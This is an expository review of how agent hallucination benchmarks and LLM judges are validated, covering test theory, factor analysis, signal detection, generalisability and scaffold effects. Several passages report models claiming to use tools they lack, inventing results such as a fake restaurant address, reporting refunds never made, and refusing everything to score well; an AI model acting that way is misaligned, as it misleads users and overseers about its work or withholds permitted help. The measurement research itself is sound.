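Because human labels are expensive, some researchers have turned to classical test theory, the branch of psychometrics that divides an observed score into a true score and random error. Several of its statistics can be computed from the judge's verdicts alone. Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that these statistics can't measure the judge's quality.

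Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu chose which of these claims each answer would contain, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present, and 180 answers yielded usable verdicts. KR-20, a measure of how consistently yes-or-no items rank the things being scored, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so this figure can't be taken as the judge's reliability.

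KR-20 depends on how much the answers differ from one another. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only the spread of quality among the answers, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. With one judge and one prompt, nothing about the judge varies, so no calculation on the verdicts can separate the judge's errors from the properties of the answers. Systematic errors can even raise KR-20, because a judge that is too generous to some answers on every item will give those answers more consistent verdicts.

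Two other statistics sound more like measures of accuracy. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how much they vary by chance. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail matches the answer's "true score" over a larger set of possible checklist items. When Zhu applied them to the correct verdicts, the dependability index ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy from 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the pass mark. Both are legitimate ways to study the checklist, for example to estimate whether an answer would pass again with different items.

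Zhu proposes using known correct labels, or varying the judge's instructions and measuring how much its verdicts change. Developers should also compute any reliability coefficient on both the correct labels and the judge's, and report how often the judge wrongly accepts a claim and how often it wrongly rejects one. In Zhu's data, the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite.

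The experiment used one judge and artificial answers, so its error rates are weak evidence about judges of agents. The main argument doesn't depend on those rates because it follows from how the statistics work. As part of the remedy, Zhu proposes a study that varies the judge's instructions, but hasn't run it. Such a study would detect only some errors, because it would miss a judge that overlooks the imaginary voucher under every wording of its instructions.

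People usually have to supply the correct labels for agent runs, and a judge that matched AgentHallu's labels perfectly would still measure how often agents give wrong answers. Developers can reduce this problem by asking annotators narrower questions about each run: whether the agent contradicted something it had observed, whether it told the user anything false, and whether the result was wrong. The run with the voucher would get "yes" for the false statement and "no" for the wrong result. Benchmark users could then calculate the rate that fits their definition of hallucination, and developers could measure the judge's error rates for each question.

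## Is agent hallucination one property, distinct from ability and caution?

Suppose the labels are now correct, and that in 200 runs the refund agent invented an order number 10 times, misread a page 6 times and reported 8 refunds it never made. The developer adds these up and reports a hallucination rate of 12%. If the company only wants to know how many runs went wrong in one of these ways, the three kinds of failure needn't have anything in common. But if the developer concludes that the agent is prone to hallucinate, the total has to reflect a tendency behind all three. In that case, agents that often invent order numbers should also tend to misread pages and report refunds they never made.

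Messick called evidence about this structural. A developer may treat a single total as a measure of a tendency only if its parts vary together in the way the theory of that tendency predicts. Psychologists usually express such a theory as a factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of an agent's scores on several tests, and f is a shorter list of underlying properties, called factors. The numbers in L, called loadings, measure how strongly each test is linked to each factor, and e contains the errors specific to each test. If there is only one factor, the errors are independent, and the scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 should have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40.

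Analysts estimate the loadings from the observed correlations. With three tests, there are three correlations and three loadings, so a single factor will fit almost any set of positive correlations. A fourth test raises the number of correlations to six but the number of loadings only to four, so the single-factor model can fail to fit, and a good fit is evidence for it.

### HalluWorld's results by category

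Liu and colleagues sorted the questions in HalluWorld into five categories. Perceptual questions concern the current observation, and memory questions concern earlier ones. Causal questions are about causes and effects, such as where a flood will spread. Uncertainty questions test whether a model recognises that it lacks the evidence to answer, and compound questions require it to combine information from several places. These are the error rates of four models on the grid levels:

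| Model | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.4% | 6.2% | 47.4% | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 17.2% | 29.0% | 0.5% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.8% | 26.6% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 24.0% | 21.5% |

The overall rate of 5.0% describes GPT-5.5 poorly, because the model almost never misreads the grid but gets a quarter of the causal questions wrong. GPT-5.4-mini has an overall rate four times as high but does slightly better on causal questions. Kimi K2.6 looks better than GPT-4o overall only because there are relatively few causal questions. If all five categories counted equally, Kimi's rate would be 13.9% and GPT-4o's 13.6%.

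To find out how far the categories vary together, we can rank all 15 model settings in the full table by their error rates in two categories and compare the ranks. (Some models appear twice, with and without extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.) Liu and colleagues don't report these correlations, but their table is enough to calculate them. If d is the difference between a setting's two ranks and n is the number of settings, then

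ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation (ρ) between perceptual and memory errors is 0.73 (Σd² = 151, so ρ = 1 − 906/3,360), with a rough 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.90. Between perceptual and causal errors, ρ is 0.44 (Σd² = 316), or 0.43 after correcting for tied ranks, with a rough 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.77.

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they assume 15 independent models. Seven of the settings are OpenAI models, and four are two Claude models, each run with thinking on and off. Related models may share training data and methods, and therefore mistakes. Removing GPT-5.4-mini alone also raises the correlation between perceptual and causal errors from 0.43 to 0.55. So the table is reasonable evidence that perceptual and memory errors have something in common, but it isn't enough to determine whether causal errors belong with them.

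### Separating a property from the method of testing it

Two categories may also correlate because the developers tested them in the same way. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several properties by several methods and arranging all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod table. Scores for the same property should correlate across methods (convergent evidence), and more strongly than they correlate with scores for other properties (discriminant evidence).

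HalluWorld lends itself to this because it tests the same categories on grid levels and in terminal logs. Twelve settings appear under the same name in both sets of results. Their published error rates give the following rank correlations, with those for the same category under both methods in bold:

| | Grid: perceptual | Grid: causal | Grid: uncertainty | Terminal: perceptual | Terminal: causal |
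|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: causal | 0.40 | | | | |
| Grid: uncertainty | 0.36 | −0.05 | | | |
| Terminal: perceptual | **0.83** | 0.36 | 0.48 | | |
| Terminal: causal | 0.78 | **0.34** | 0.56 | 0.93 | |
| Terminal: uncertainty | 0.62 | 0.29 | **0.76** | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The causal category is poorly supported. A model's causal errors on the grid predict its causal errors in the terminal (0.34) no better than they predict its perceptual errors there (0.36). Predicting a flood and working out from a log why a command failed may be different skills.

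The terminal categories are hard to tell apart, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.93. This is probably partly because Liu and colleagues allowed thinking models about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of output but capped the others at 256, which they acknowledge isn't a controlled comparison. All six thinking settings made fewer perceptual and causal errors in the terminal than any of the six others. That split alone would produce a correlation of about 0.76, even if the order within each group were random.

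The uncertainty category looks most like a separate property. Its scores on the grid and in the terminal correlate at 0.76, which is higher than any of its correlations with other categories, either on the grid or across the two methods. Its grid scores are also only weakly related to whether the model was thinking. But with 12 settings, the interval around the 0.76 correlation runs from about 0.33 to 0.93. The category also measures willingness to say "cannot determine", so the correlation between the grid and the terminal may reflect caution.

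Results from individual models can provide stronger evidence than these correlations. On HalluWorld's chess questions, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking got 1 of 48 memory questions and 48 of 100 causal questions wrong, while GPT-5.4-mini with thinking got 36 and 13 wrong, respectively. If a single tendency produced both kinds of error, the model with more of it should have done worse on both. On the grid, thinking lowered Sonnet 4.6's perceptual error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised its causal error rate from 19.7% to 24.0%, and Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. In the terminal, however, more thinking improved Sonnet's results in every category. A general tendency to hallucinate may still exist, but it can't explain these differences by itself.

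### Taking model size into account

With thousands of models instead of 15, researchers can fit factor models properly, but they face another problem because large models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the two usual ways of analysing benchmark scores each leave something out.

Factor models allow for errors specific to each test, but they ignore the language model's size, so the strongest factor may mostly reflect size. Scaling laws predict performance from size or computing power, but they ignore test-specific errors. A recent version summarises many benchmark scores by principal components, the combinations of scores that capture the most variation. If this method is treated as a model of capabilities, an awkwardly worded test can distort the estimates.

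Kearns combines the two in a "structured capabilities model":

1. Adjust each score for guessing and stretch the scale near its ends. If B is the proportion correct and c is the proportion expected from guessing, the new score is log((B − c)/(1 − B)), apart from constants. This allows for the usual S-shaped curve, in which performance stays near the guessing level, climbs, and then flattens out.
2. Let each capability depend partly on size: f = w log(n) + u, where n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), w is the effect of size, and u is whatever size doesn't explain.
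3. Let the scores depend on the capabilities and on errors peculiar to each test, as in an ordinary factor model.

Kearns fitted the structured model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of model size, and that the general ability factor in an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac probably was too.

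The results don't quite support that. Kearns also fitted a version with the stretched scale but without model size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the change of scale broke up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two statistics that weigh fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the other measures of fit. A simpler calculation in the thesis is more informative about size. When Kearns subtracted the score that size predicted for each model, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which suggests that size explains some, but far from all, of what the tasks share.

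Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict the top fifth of scores on a task left out of the model. The structured model had a lower average error than the scaling-law method (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

Applying this model to hallucination would answer a useful question, namely whether some agents hallucinate more than their size would lead us to expect, and do so on every kind of test. But it would require data that nobody seems to have collected:

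- **More agents.** Kearns's model has 129 quantities to estimate, which is hopeless with 15 settings. A smaller model with one factor for hallucination and one for ability, and four tests of each, would have 17. With 100 independent agents, the interval around a correlation of 0.73 would shrink to about 0.62 to 0.81.
- **A substitute for size.** Developers of leading proprietary models rarely publish their size. Scores on separate tests of ability could take its place.
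- **Counts instead of percentages.** GLM-5 made no errors on the grid's uncertainty questions, and the logarithm in step 1 is undefined for a perfect score. A model of the number of errors out of the number of questions avoids this.
- **Varied scaffolds.** If every agent uses the same scaffold, the analysis can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

The analysts should also state in advance which tests belong to which factor. Kearns grouped the tests into factors based on the data, then named the factors by looking at the tasks. The thesis recommends the stricter approach for future work.

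### Is a low hallucination rate just a sign of ability?

HalluWorld's chess questions show how closely hallucination and ability can be connected. GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of them wrong without thinking and 0.3% with it. Under HalluWorld's definition, thinking almost eliminated the model's hallucinations, but it is more natural to say that the model had been guessing and could now work out the position.

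To check whether two hallucination tests share anything beyond ability, a researcher can calculate their partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for a third score. If the tests correlate at r with each other and at a and b with a separate test of ability, it is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two hallucination tests correlate at 0.60 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with ability. Controlling for ability, the correlation between the tests is 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22. Most of the apparent convergent evidence for hallucination therefore reflects able models doing well on both tests.

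Another control keeps the task the same and adds only something likely to induce hallucination. Liu and colleagues came close to this when they gave models a chessboard and a written record of the position with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate with thinking rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. Since the board was still visible, the increase suggests that the models sometimes relied on the false record instead. But the comparison condition had no record, and GPT-4o's error rate fell from 62.9% to 57.8%, perhaps because a mostly correct record helps a model that struggles to read the board. A third condition with a fully correct record would isolate the effect of the swapped pieces.

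Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to isolate the sources of hallucination by writing separate questions for each. Their 9,448 text questions, none of which are agent tasks, test for missing knowledge, wrong or outdated knowledge, faulty reasoning, and failure to follow instructions. Across 24 models, the rank correlations between the four error rates range from 0.26, for wrong knowledge and instruction-following, to 0.68, for wrong knowledge and reasoning. All six correlations are positive, as we would expect if the four kinds of error had a common cause, but most are moderate.

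That common cause could easily be ability, because Wu and colleagues define the hallucination rate as 100 minus the score. Under this definition, a model hallucinates when it fails a maths problem or uses a comma after being told not to. PRISM's categories also use different kinds of tasks, so we can't separate the source of an error from the method of testing it. Wrong knowledge and failure to follow instructions may appear to have little in common because answering factual questions is unlike writing to a set length. With 24 models, the correlation of 0.26 also has a 95% interval of about −0.16 to 0.60.

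### What would an agent that always refuses score?

An agent can also avoid hallucinating by doing nothing. If all 100 test cases for the refund agent involve a missing order, an agent that turns every customer away gets a perfect score. To detect this, the developer can give each case a solvable twin with the same wording, tools and length, in which the order exists. It then helps to run some trivial agents through both sets:

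| Agent | Pays although the order is missing | Refuses although the order exists | Correct refusals minus false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Pays everyone | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 10% | 5% | 85 points |

Ranking agents by the first column alone would put the one that refuses everyone above the one that checks. HalluWorld's terminal questions are less vulnerable to this because "cannot determine" is the right answer to only about a fifth of them. A model that always gave that answer would score perfectly on uncertainty but have an overall error rate of about 80%.

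The twin cases also make it possible to use signal detection theory to separate an agent's caution from its ability to tell the two situations apart. Suppose the agent has an internal signal of how suspicious a case looks and refuses whenever the signal passes a threshold. The signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 2 higher when the order is missing. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the agent correctly refuses in 84% of cases where the order is missing and wrongly refuses in 16% of cases where it is genuine. If the developer lowers the threshold by 1, these figures rise to 98% and 50%. The agent's hallucination rate, the share of missing-order cases in which it fails to refuse, drops from 16% to 2%, although the agent is no better at telling missing orders from genuine ones.

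The standard measure of how well the agent tells the cases apart is

d′ = z(correct refusal rate) − z(false refusal rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. In this example d′ is 2 before and after the change. Real agents won't follow the model exactly, but reporting both refusal rates lets readers see whether a drop in hallucination came with more refusals.

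### Answer formats and giveaway wording

Some differences between models come from how a test presents information and what form of answer it accepts. Liu and colleagues presented grid levels either as a structured list of objects or as a picture made of text characters. When models had to count objects in the picture, o3-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy, while GPT models without thinking fell to between 13% and 25%. A developer who used only the picture would have mistaken much of this difficulty with reading layouts for a tendency to hallucinate.

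Answer format raises a similar problem. In the terminal tests, a program accepts only answers in a fixed form, such as "outcome=ok". If it counts incomplete or badly formatted answers as wrong, a model that reached its 256-token limit would appear to have hallucinated. Developers can check for this by giving the model the correct answer and asking it only to rewrite that answer in the required form. They should also report unreadable answers separately from false ones, and repeat part of the test in a second format to see whether the models' ranking changes.

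The opposite danger is that an item's wording gives the answer away. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tested this on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the correct answers from features such as the words and word pairs in each question. The classifiers couldn't reason about law or causation, but on several benchmarks they predicted the answers well above chance. Some language models also did better on the questions that the classifiers got right, which suggests that the models may use the same cues, though Pacchiardi and colleagues don't consider this conclusive.

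The developer of a hallucination benchmark could train such a classifier to predict which cases are unsolvable. If the twins are well matched, the classifier should do no better than chance. It would probably do much better than chance on MIRAGE-Bench's unachievable goals if the solvable tasks never mentioned anything as odd as "Company eye".

### Does training a model to reason make it hallucinate?

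Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing different models. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) instead changed how a model was trained and measured the effect on its hallucinations, which is closer to what the causal account of validity requires.

SimpleToolHalluBench uses 296 software tools, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address. For each tool, GPT-4o wrote two requests that a model can't fulfil without it, and human reviewers removed those that a model could answer from general knowledge. In one condition, the user names the tool but the model has no tools at all. In the other, the user describes a task and the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both conditions, the correct response is to say that the necessary tool is missing. A judge model marks the response as a hallucination if the model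 claims to have the missing tool, tries to create or use it, or answers the question without it. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, claimed to have used the address tool and reported that the restaurant was at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues trained this model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, on tasks that require tools. In the standard version, the model had to write out its reasoning before acting. In another, it called tools directly. They also tried to repair the reasoning version by adding an instruction not to use tools that weren't provided, and by training it further on pairs of good and bad responses (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). The reward in the table measures success on tasks for which the right tools are available.

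| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Reward | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained without reasoning | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained with reasoning, then DPO | 0.34 | 55.8% | 71.4% |
| Trained with reasoning, plus the instruction | 0.44 | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| Trained with reasoning | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100.0% |

The effect appears across different models and training methods. Yin and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, each with an ordinary version and one that reasons more. In all eight pairs, the reasoning version hallucinated more in both conditions. Some of the differences were small. With no tool, Kimi K2's hallucination rate rose from 1.0% to 4.4%, or from about 3 to 13 of the 296 requests. The cleanest comparisons involve Qwen3 models, whose thinking can be switched on and off without retraining.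 With an irrelevant tool, thinking raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 36.2% to 56.8%, but the 32-billion-parameter model's only from 46.6% to 50.7%.

These results count against lack of ability as an explanation, because the model became much worse at recognizing that it had no tools even as it got better at using them. After the training with reasoning, its score on a separate test of multi-turn tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, while its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than three points. Familiarity with the answer format can't fully explain the results either. In the condition with an irrelevant tool, the model may have produced a call out of habit, because the prompt describes how to call functions, much as in training. But in the condition with no tools, the prompt is only "You are a helpful assistant", and the rate still rose to 90.2%.

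It is less clear whether reasoning itself is the cause. Yin and colleagues point out that the versions trained with and without reasoning had the same data, rewards and settings. But the version with reasoning learned far more: its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other. A fairer comparison would match the versions by reward, for instance by testing the reasoning version from when its reward reached 0.28. Yin and colleagues saved a copy of that version every 100 steps, so they could probably do this.

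The table suggests a simpler explanation, that training mainly changed how readily the model calls a tool. Reward and both hallucination rates always rise together from one row to the next, as they would if the model became more eager to call tools, since an eager model does well when the right tool is available and badly when it isn't. SimpleToolHalluBench can't rule this out because it has no solvable versions of its tasks, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score of 0%. Yin and colleagues themselves describe the trained model as "over-eager" and introduce the benchmark as a test of whether agents can abstain.

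Testing the same requests with the right tool available would provide the missing comparison. The original model correctly refuses 65.2% of requests when the tool is missing. If it wrongly refused 30% when the tool was available, its d′ would be 0.39 + 0.52, or about 0.9. The trained model correctly refuses only 9.8%. If its false refusal rate were about 1.4%, its d′ would still be about 0.9, and training would have changed only how readily it acts. At 5%, its d′ would be about 0.35, and training would also have made it worse at detecting whether it had the tool.

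Yin and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the model's internal activity, by training a classifier on it to tell correct responses from hallucinated ones. In the later layers, the classifier was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence of a distinct internal state, particularly because their formula measures accuracy on the same responses they used to train the classifier.

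Yin and colleagues also trained the same model on school maths problems, without tools, and its tool hallucinations still increased, which may support a broader tendency. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked maths solutions. Its error rate on maths fell from 95% to 89%, but its rate of wrong knowledge rose from 43% to 67%, and its rate of failing to follow instructions rose from 35% to 62%. That model may simply have got worse at everything except maths. Yin and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, though they checked instruction-following only for the model trained on tools, not the one trained on maths.

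Still, school maths problems always have an answer, so training on them never rewards a model for saying that it can't find one. Loss of abstention could therefore explain this result too. Researchers could test this by adding training problems that lack a necessary number and rewarding the model for pointing that out. If tool hallucinations then stopped rising while the model's maths continued to improve, lack of practice in abstaining would be the likely cause. Researchers could also test the trained model on requests for which it has the right tool but the tool returns an error or an easily misread result. A general tendency to hallucinate should produce more invented and misread results there as well, whereas a model that had only become too eager to call tools should report those results as accurately as before.

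## Do scores carry over to other tasks, scaffolds and real use?

Suppose the refund agent's 12% does reflect a tendency to hallucinate, and the company wants to rely on that score next month, with new customers and perhaps a new scaffold. The agent might get 5% or 25% with 200 different items, a second run or another judge. Even if the score stayed the same every time, it could still mislead the company, because real customers create situations that no version of the test contains. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. Calling a system fit for purpose means predicting that it will perform acceptably on future tasks, and a score that recurs only under test conditions doesn't justify that prediction.

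### Generalisability theory

The standard tool for the first problem is generalisability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It divides measurement error by source, such as raters, items and occasions, whereas classical test theory puts all error into one term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains this distinction and applies the theory to human and AI raters of a Chinese exam.

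A developer first decides what to compare (here, models) and which conditions could just as well have been different (here, tasks and judges). Suppose that every model attempts every task and every judge labels every run. The variation that affects the ranking of the models then has four parts:

- σ²m is the variance of the models' average hallucination rates over all the tasks and judges the developer would accept.
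- σ²mt is the variance that arises because some models do unusually badly on some tasks.
- σ²mj is the variance that arises because some judges are unusually harsh on some models.
- σ²mtj,e is everything else, including chance.

With nt tasks and nj judges, the generalisability coefficient is

σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mt/nt + σ²mj/nj + σ²mtj,e/(nt·nj))

The generalizability coefficient estimates the squared correlation between the models' scores on this test and their averages over all acceptable tasks and judges. If the coefficient is 1, a new set of tasks and judges would rank the models in the same order.

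Suppose a pilot study gives variances of 0.010, 0.060, 0.002 and 0.120, in that order. The first means that the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 50 tasks and one judge, the coefficient is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.0012 + 0.002 + 0.0024), or 0.64. The developer can now work out what a larger test would achieve before paying for it:

| Tasks | Judges | Verdicts per model | Coefficient |
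|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.83 |

Using four judges on 50 tasks gives a slightly higher coefficient than using one judge on 200, with a quarter as many agent runs. With a single judge, the coefficient can't exceed 0.010/0.012, or 0.83, however many tasks are added, because extra tasks don't reduce the judge's bias for or against particular models.

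The formula leaves out how hard the tasks are and how strict the judges are on average. These affect every model equally, so they don't change a ranking, but they do matter when the company wants to know whether the rate is really 12%. If the variance is 0.040 for task difficulty and 0.004 for judge strictness, the coefficient for the level of the score, with 50 tasks and one judge, is 0.010/(0.0156 + 0.0008 + 0.004), or 0.49. The test is therefore more reliable for ranking agents than for estimating their hallucination rates.

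*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this kind of calculation. Repetitions and rewordings must be interchangeable, effects must add up with nothing more complicated than two-way interactions, and the random effects must be independent and average zero. Data from agents strain these assumptions in several ways:

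- Developers seldom draw tasks from a defined population, and some tasks are near-copies of others.
- Outcomes are yes or no, so their variance depends on the rate. It is 0.21 for an agent that hallucinates 30% of the time and 0.02 for one that does so 2% of the time. A pilot study on weak agents therefore says little about strong ones.
- In live runs, two agents given the same task soon see different pages. The task is a shared condition, but the tenth step isn't.
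- Related models may share their errors.

The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If the developer drops the weak ones and σ²m falls from 0.010 to 0.002, the coefficient for 50 tasks and one judge falls from 0.64 to 0.26, even though the test is the same.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to agents, with scaffolds in place of judges. Its main data were 29,923 runs, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on nine benchmarks. These benchmarks measure whether an agent completes its task, not whether it hallucinates, but the results show how far an agent's score can depend on its surroundings.

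Hardy and colleagues ranked fixed systems, each consisting of one model in one scaffold, and found coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994 across the nine benchmarks. When they used the same runs to rank models irrespective of scaffold, the coefficients ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. How well a model suits a particular scaffold is part of a system's performance, but it counts as error when the claim is about the model alone.

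They also estimated how well the rankings from two scaffolds agree on the same tasks. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a scientific programming benchmark, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark. If r is the agreement between two scaffolds, the reliability of an average over n scaffolds is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). For Online-Mind2Web, a developer would need 17 scaffolds to reach a reliability of 0.75. However, the 95% interval for r runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the number needed could be anything from three to about 750. The interval is this wide mainly because the leaderboard has only two scaffolds for most benchmarks.

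Adding similar tasks would help much less. Even an unlimited number would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097 on any benchmark, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75, because quirks of one benchmark that favour a particular model would then affect the score less. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The same reasoning suggests that a developer who can run 200 hallucination items should draw them from several independently built benchmarks, provided that these measure the same construct.

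The refund company is buying a system, so the higher coefficients are the relevant ones as long as the vendor doesn't change the scaffold. A benchmark that publishes hallucination rates for models, as MIRAGE-Bench does, makes a more fragile claim. Zhang and colleagues collected its snapshots with one scaffold per environment, mostly the environment's default, so the results can't show whether a model would keep its rank with another scaffold.

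### What changes when the scaffold changes

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) examined how a scaffold can alter a score. He tested six leading models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers.

Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points each. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers. It usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies were answering a different kind of question from the benchmark's.

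Some individual models' scores changed much more than the averages. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. In the terms of generalisability theory, the scaffold's average effect was small (0.5% of the variation in outcomes), but its interaction with particular models was sometimes large, and such interactions change rankings. Gringras's coefficient for a composite safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the data are compatible with anything from a useless composite to a very good one.

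Gringras didn't test for hallucinated actions, but scaffolds probably affect them too. A scaffold controls which earlier results stay in the model's context, and if an order number is dropped, the model may well make one up.

### The format of the environment

Two scaffolds may also describe the same environment differently. HalluWorld's grid levels come as a list of objects, a text picture, or a "memory" format that combines the two and adds earlier observations. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 answered 1.1% of questions wrongly with the list, 3.1% with the picture and 21.3% with the memory format.

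The published rates for 15 model settings in these three formats are enough for a small generalisability study. The variance is 38 between models and 69 between formats (in squared percentage points), so by this estimate the choice of format matters more to the reported rate than the choice of model. The remaining variance is 23, which includes the tendency of particular models to do badly in particular formats. For ranking models, the coefficient is 38/(38 + 23), or 0.62, when using one format and 0.83 when averaging over all three. For the level of the rate, the coefficient for one format is only 38/(38 + 69 + 23), or 0.29.

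The estimate probably exaggerates the effect of format. At least in the live version of the test, Liu and colleagues used the memory format mainly on levels about causes and uncertainty, and the list mainly on levels about perception and on tours of several rooms. Some of the variance between formats may therefore come from the questions. Comparing formats within the same level is fairer, and the live version allows 30 such comparisons. Across the six perceptual levels, the hallucination rate was on average 14.3 points lower with the list than with the picture, and it was lower on five of the six. On one multi-room level, the difference was 39 points. These comparisons are also imperfect, because the routes through a level could differ between formats. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that format changes the rate by less than five points for most models.

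Gringras found differences of a similar size when he turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Scores on four benchmarks changed by about 5 to 20 points, rising on some and falling on others. He marked the multiple-choice answers with a program and the open-ended ones with a judge model, so the change in marking may explain part of the difference. This matters little to people who use the scores, since a new format usually needs a new way of marking.

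### Simulated users

Many agent benchmarks use another language model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared these simulators with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulators underestimated agents' success with real users on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. The simulators also asked more questions than real users and were more polite. Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations predicted agents' results less accurately for the first group.

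This experiment measured success, but the customer's behaviour could plausibly affect hallucination too. If a simulated customer patiently repeats the order number when asked, the refund agent doesn't need to invent one. A real customer may send a photograph showing only half the number and then stop replying, so the agent may make up the rest. Simulators can also hallucinate. If the simulated customer makes up an order number and the agent faithfully looks it up, a judge that sees only the failed refund may blame the agent.

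A developer could estimate the effect by treating the simulator as another facet and running the same agents with three or four simulators. But simulators that share a trait, such as excessive politeness, will produce similar results that still differ from those with real customers. Detecting that difference requires a sample of conversations with real people.

### One run or several

Two agents can have the same hallucination rate for different reasons. Suppose agent A hallucinates every time on 12% of the items and never on the others, while agent B has a 12% chance of hallucinating on every item. A single run gives both a score of about 12%. After eight runs, A has still hallucinated on only 12% of the items, but B has hallucinated at least once on about 64% of them (1 − 0.88⁸). A company using A can find the cases where it hallucinates and send them to a person. It can't do that with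 B, although running B twice and comparing the results might catch many of its errors.

Benchmarks that run each item once can't separate random variation from the peculiarities of a particular combination of model, scaffold and task. Hardy and colleagues had this problem with the leaderboard data because it rarely included repeated runs of the same combination. MIRAGE-Bench and HalluWorld mostly reduce the problem by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the model allows it. This makes a test easier to repeat, but the scores describe the agent at a setting that a company may not use.

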